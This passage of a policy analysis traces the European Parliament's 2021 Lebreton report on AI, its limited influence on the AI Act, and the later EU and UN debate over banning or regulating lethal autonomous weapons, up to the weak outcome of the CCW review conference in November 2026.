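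Commission officials may still have read the report without citing it, as Lebreton's draft had been available since July 2020. They may also have thought that a text with "international law" and "military uses" in its title had little to do with a single-market bill. But crediting Lebreton would require other evidence, and the public documents point to other sources.

The ethics resolution has a much better claim to have influenced the AI Act. Parliament adopted it under Article 225, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to respond to such requests with legislation. The memorandum refers to that promise and says the proposal takes the resolution into account. MEPs had attached a complete draft regulation, based on a report by the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco. *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights* records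 their call for a harmonised framework, particularly for high-risk technologies. Their draft also required full human oversight of such technologies and the ability to halt them, three months before Parliament adopted paragraph 3 of the Lebreton report.

Most of the ideas that the report shares with the AI Act predate both. In 2018 the Commission appointed a 52-member expert group, whose ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Two months later the group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. The White Paper of February 2020 included human oversight among the possible requirements for high-risk AI, and gave a stop button in a driverless car as an example. More than 1,200 contributors responded to the consultation on the White Paper.

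Lebreton's committee used the same material. The report's preamble cites both the expert group's guidelines and the White Paper, and recital G calls the group's principles a good starting point, though not enough to protect people. These shared sources would make the report and the AI Act similar even if neither had influenced the other.

The definitions are a better test, because MEPs gave the Commission exact wording and asked it to adopt that wording. Their definition of an AI system was close to one the Commission had published in 2018, which also referred to intelligent behaviour, some degree of autonomy and specific goals. By 2021 the Commission preferred a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Commission quoted this definition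 and wrote a very similar one into Article 3. It did not adopt Parliament's definition of "autonomous".

The timing adds little to Lebreton's case. Von der Leyen had promised legislation in 2019, and the Commission's internal review board was already examining a draft impact assessment in December 2020. Wahl reported that the proposal was due in spring 2021. The Commission would have published one that spring whether or not Parliament had adopted the report in January. Officials could still have changed details in the last three months, but any late change that came from Lebreton should appear in the proposal and not in earlier texts. The Commission adopted none of the requests that set his report apart: a framework covering the military, the two definitions and strict limits on election deepfakes.

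The Commission's formal reply to the resolution, listed in the European Parliament file as SP(2021)223, cannot show whether the resolution influenced the AI Act proposal, because the Commission sent it 79 days after publishing the proposal. By then officials could point to any overlap between the two texts, whatever its cause.

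## What followed in the EU debate on autonomous weapons

MEPs had asked for a common position on autonomous weapons among EU governments, a legally binding international instrument and a ban on systems outside human control. By December 2026 governments had delivered none of these. The nearest success is a limit on what EU money can pay for, which Parliament had secured before it voted on the Lebreton report.

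### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund pays for military research and development. Article 10 of its founding regulation bars it from funding lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. The regulation dates from 29 April 2021, three months after the vote on the report, but negotiators must have settled the exclusion before the vote, because MEPs welcomed the agreement on it in the report itself.

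Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a study for the French research institute IRIS, describes the negotiation partly as a dispute over wording. The governments preferred "sufficient" human control, but Parliament got them to accept "meaningful", the word in its resolutions. Of the two resolutions he discusses, only the 2018 one came early enough to have helped Parliament secure that change.

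The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, as four imaginary projects show:

- A swarm of drones hunts infantry and nobody can call it back. The Fund cannot pay for this.
- An armed drone picks its own targets and fires unless a supervisor stops it. The Fund probably could pay, because Article 10 requires the possibility of control and not a human decision. On Santopinto's reading, the supervisor could simply watch.
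- A gun shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. The Fund could pay, because Article 10 leaves room for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".
- A weapon finds and destroys unoccupied radar stations by itself. The Fund apparently could pay, since the exclusion covers only strikes against humans.

The supervised drone meets the standard in paragraph 34 of the Lebreton report but not the one in paragraph 27. The Fund's test is therefore closer to the more permissive of Parliament's two standards.

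Santopinto also worries about the defensive exception. An air-defence system can destroy crewed aircraft, and an army may be able to turn it against targets on the ground, as Russia reportedly did with its S-300 missiles in Ukraine. As of April 2024, he had no information that the EU had paid for autonomous lethal technology, but he argues that the rules would not stop it from doing so.

Article 10 restricts only the Fund, so a government can still develop any of the four weapons with its own money. The preamble of the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) notes that the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, whose regulation would repeal the one governing the Defence Fund. Legislators would then have to write the exclusion into the new rules to keep it.

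### Parliament's later texts

According to Santopinto, MEPs kept pressing the Council for six years from 2018 to adopt a common position against weapons without meaningful human control. On military AI more broadly, he says, they asked for a human in the loop, clear legal responsibility and EU leadership at the UN. He cites the 2021 resolution for these requests and also refers readers to Parliament's January 2023 resolution on defence policy.

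He nevertheless thinks that MEPs softened their stance as AI became unavoidable in the military, and that the 2021 text is far more ambiguous than the 2018 text. It is more ambiguous, but MEPs' near-unanimous vote in 2021 to ban systems wholly outside human control suggests that their stance softened only to a limited extent.

Later writers who need a definition have tended to use the one in the 2018 resolution. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards comprehensive regulation* (2025) did so after finding none in the documents that EU legislative bodies had adopted since July 2023. Santopinto also uses the 2018 definition, although he analyses the Lebreton report at length. The choice makes little difference, because the 2021 definition is almost identical.

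By January 2026 Parliament's attention had moved to the war in Ukraine. MEPs noted that drones had caused more casualties there than any other weapon. On 22 January, five years after the Lebreton report, they adopted a resolution on drones by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The preamble lists dozens of documents, including the Defence Fund regulation and UN recommendations on LAWS, but not the 2018 or 2021 resolutions.

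MEPs now wanted more autonomy in European weapons. In paragraph 81 they encouraged governments to bring "swarm autonomy" into the European defence industry, and in paragraph 120 they asked for Defence Fund money for research on "AI autonomy". In paragraph 57 they recommended drone strike teams "with autonomous decision cycles" in every member state's brigades. They probably meant that soldiers should be able to act without waiting for headquarters, since the preceding paragraph praises Ukraine's decentralised drone units, which platoons control. If so, the phrase is not the complete reversal of the 2018 position that it sounds like.

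Paragraph 91 is closer to what Lebreton had proposed. In it, MEPs asked the Commission for a binding EU framework for military drone operations, including rules of engagement and "ethical safeguards". This is a narrower version of the common military framework in paragraph 1 of his report, but the MEPs gave a different reason for it. They wanted armed forces to work together more easily and launch joint operations faster.

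### Why the governments have no common position

A common position would commit all 27 governments to the same line in international talks. Parliament can ask for one but cannot adopt it. As Santopinto explains, the decision belongs to the Council and the member states, which would have to agree unanimously. A single government could therefore block a position in favour of a ban.

EU governments do agree on general statements. In September 2020, four months before the vote on the Lebreton report, the EU's foreign policy chief Josep Borrell issued one for the UN talks. He asked that autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law and remain under "sufficient" human supervision, but did not define "sufficient". As of 2024, neither the Council nor the Commission had adopted a definition of the weapons.

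Agreeing on a treaty is harder. Pribetich's report for a committee of the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026), lists Belgium, Austria, Germany, Spain and France as supporters of a binding instrument in some form. Some countries want to move much faster than others. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to a group of seven that wanted states to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

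France's position is the hardest to determine. In 2018 France wanted a non-binding political declaration. The committee that published Pribetich's report also asked the government to publicly clarify its position on autonomy in lethal weapons, presumably because the deputies were not sure what it was.

Even governments that agree on human control may mean different things by it, as the title of the Lieber Institute's survey of European approaches, *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), suggests. Governments also have military programmes to protect. In January 2024 the European Defence Agency, through which they cooperate on equipment, approved a plan for autonomous systems that runs to 2038 and includes swarms operating across land, air and sea.

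### The French resolution

In June 2026 the French National Assembly's European Affairs Committee tried to revive the idea of a common position. The version it adopted of the *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) cites the European Parliament's resolutions of 12 September 2018 and 20 January 2021 together. This is an unusually clear case of later politicians using the Lebreton report as a precedent.

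Later contributions to the debate mostly took Parliament's 2018 position from Lebreton's report. Pribetich, who proposed a later resolution and wrote the committee's report on it, says that the 2021 text reaffirmed the earlier call for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. He does not mention the "last resort" sentence there, or the half of the text about civil uses. He also gets the title wrong twice, once calling it a resolution on principles for military AI and once a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons.

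In 2021 the Socialists in the European Parliament complained that the Lebreton report failed to respect the 2018 position. Five years later Pribetich, a French Socialist, cited the report as proof of continuity. Emmanuel Maurel, a member of his committee, had been the Left's shadow rapporteur on the report and had voted against it.

The proposal's title calls for a common European position, but its requests are weaker than that. The committee asked the French government to put the subject on the agenda of the EU institutions, without saying what position the EU should take or how to get 27 governments to accept it. It was more specific about the UN, where it wanted negotiations based on an existing draft to open in November 2026. It also called for an international conference of like-minded states.

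The committee did not want to ban every weapon with autonomous functions. French doctrine distinguishes lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA, in the French acronym) from lethal weapon systems that "integrate autonomy" (SALIA). France rejects SALA because they could change their own rules of use or strike without human approval. SALIA may be acceptable if commanders define their use in advance and a human makes the final decision to attack. The deputies wrote this distinction into their text, citing an April 2021 opinion from the defence ministry's ethics committee.

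The result closely resembles paragraph 34 of the Lebreton report, but the deputies cite the ethics committee as their source.

### A ban or regulated use

The case for a ban starts from the law of war, under which soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Pribetich argues that these judgments require an understanding of people and circumstances that no AI system can reliably reproduce in complex combat. Progress in AI could weaken this argument, but it would do less to weaken his next one, which is about scale. If a system misidentifies 1% of its targets, at ten strikes a day it makes one mistake every ten days, and officers have time to investigate. At 2,000 strikes a day it makes 20 mistakes a day, and many people could die before anyone notices the pattern.

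Pribetich argues that responsibility would be hard to assign whatever the error rate. Courts generally have to show that a particular person acted with intent or negligence, but a decision by an autonomous weapon may involve programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians, each of whom could plausibly blame another. He also expects that without common rules there will be an arms race, as each country adds autonomy for fear of falling behind. He cites the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines as evidence that collective rules can reduce that pressure, and says such treaties can even change the behaviour of states that do not join them.

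Supporters of regulated use can answer that some autonomy protects people. A missile may arrive too quickly for an operator to approve each shot, and Santopinto thinks it would be absurd to ban air defences that can save more lives than they take. The 2018 resolution left such systems out of its definition for that reason. Pribetich partly agrees, and he does not want to ban military AI in general. He notes that mines and traps have long killed without an operator, so autonomy alone cannot be the test.

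The two sides therefore disagree less about autonomy than about whether humans can really control the weapons. Santopinto distinguishes a human decision from human control. A law that requires a human decision stops a manufacturer from selling a weapon that chooses by itself to kill, but one that requires only control lets the manufacturer build that weapon and add a supervisor, who may do nothing.

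Pribetich makes a related objection to France's own distinction, which he finds too formal. Governments could build weapons that stay just below the legal limit, then switch them to greater autonomy once a war begins. This is a serious problem for regulated use, but it also affects a ban on uncontrolled weapons. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone needs permission to fire, and its owner might remove that requirement with a software update.

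### The UN talks

Many supporters of a treaty now favour a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Governments tried to turn this idea into a treaty within the CCW, the UN convention whose talks MEPs had backed.

In 2023 the parties to the convention told their expert group to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and produced a draft known as the rolling text. By the end of the last session, on 4 September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of that draft, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions. These included 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The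 organisation counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument in general.

A majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus. All 128 parties have to accept a decision (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), far more than the 27 member states needed for unanimity in the EU. The common position that MEPs wanted could have made the Europeans more coherent in Geneva, but it would not have let them overcome a veto.

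The EU has no vote there and has attended as an observer since 1995, while each member state has its own seat. In the week before the November 2026 review conference, Russia accused the EU of politicising the meetings and demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, objected that Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller meetings ended without adopting their agendas. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too.

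Most governments at the conference supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Its wording became weaker as the week went on, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the plan's main terms in square brackets, the sign that they had not agreed on them. One proposal replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
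2. On Friday afternoon they discussed a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that would be.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This kept the two tiers but no longer promised a treaty.
4. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 both had gone.

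States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. The mandate still allows a treaty, but either country can block one at any later stage. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. His account of the negotiations mentions neither of Parliament's resolutions.

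The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had already urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the 1997 treaty against landmines. The French committee's proposal for a conference of like-minded states is similar. Russia and the United States could not veto such a process, though they probably would not sign the resulting treaty. EU governments could join the process individually without waiting for a common position.
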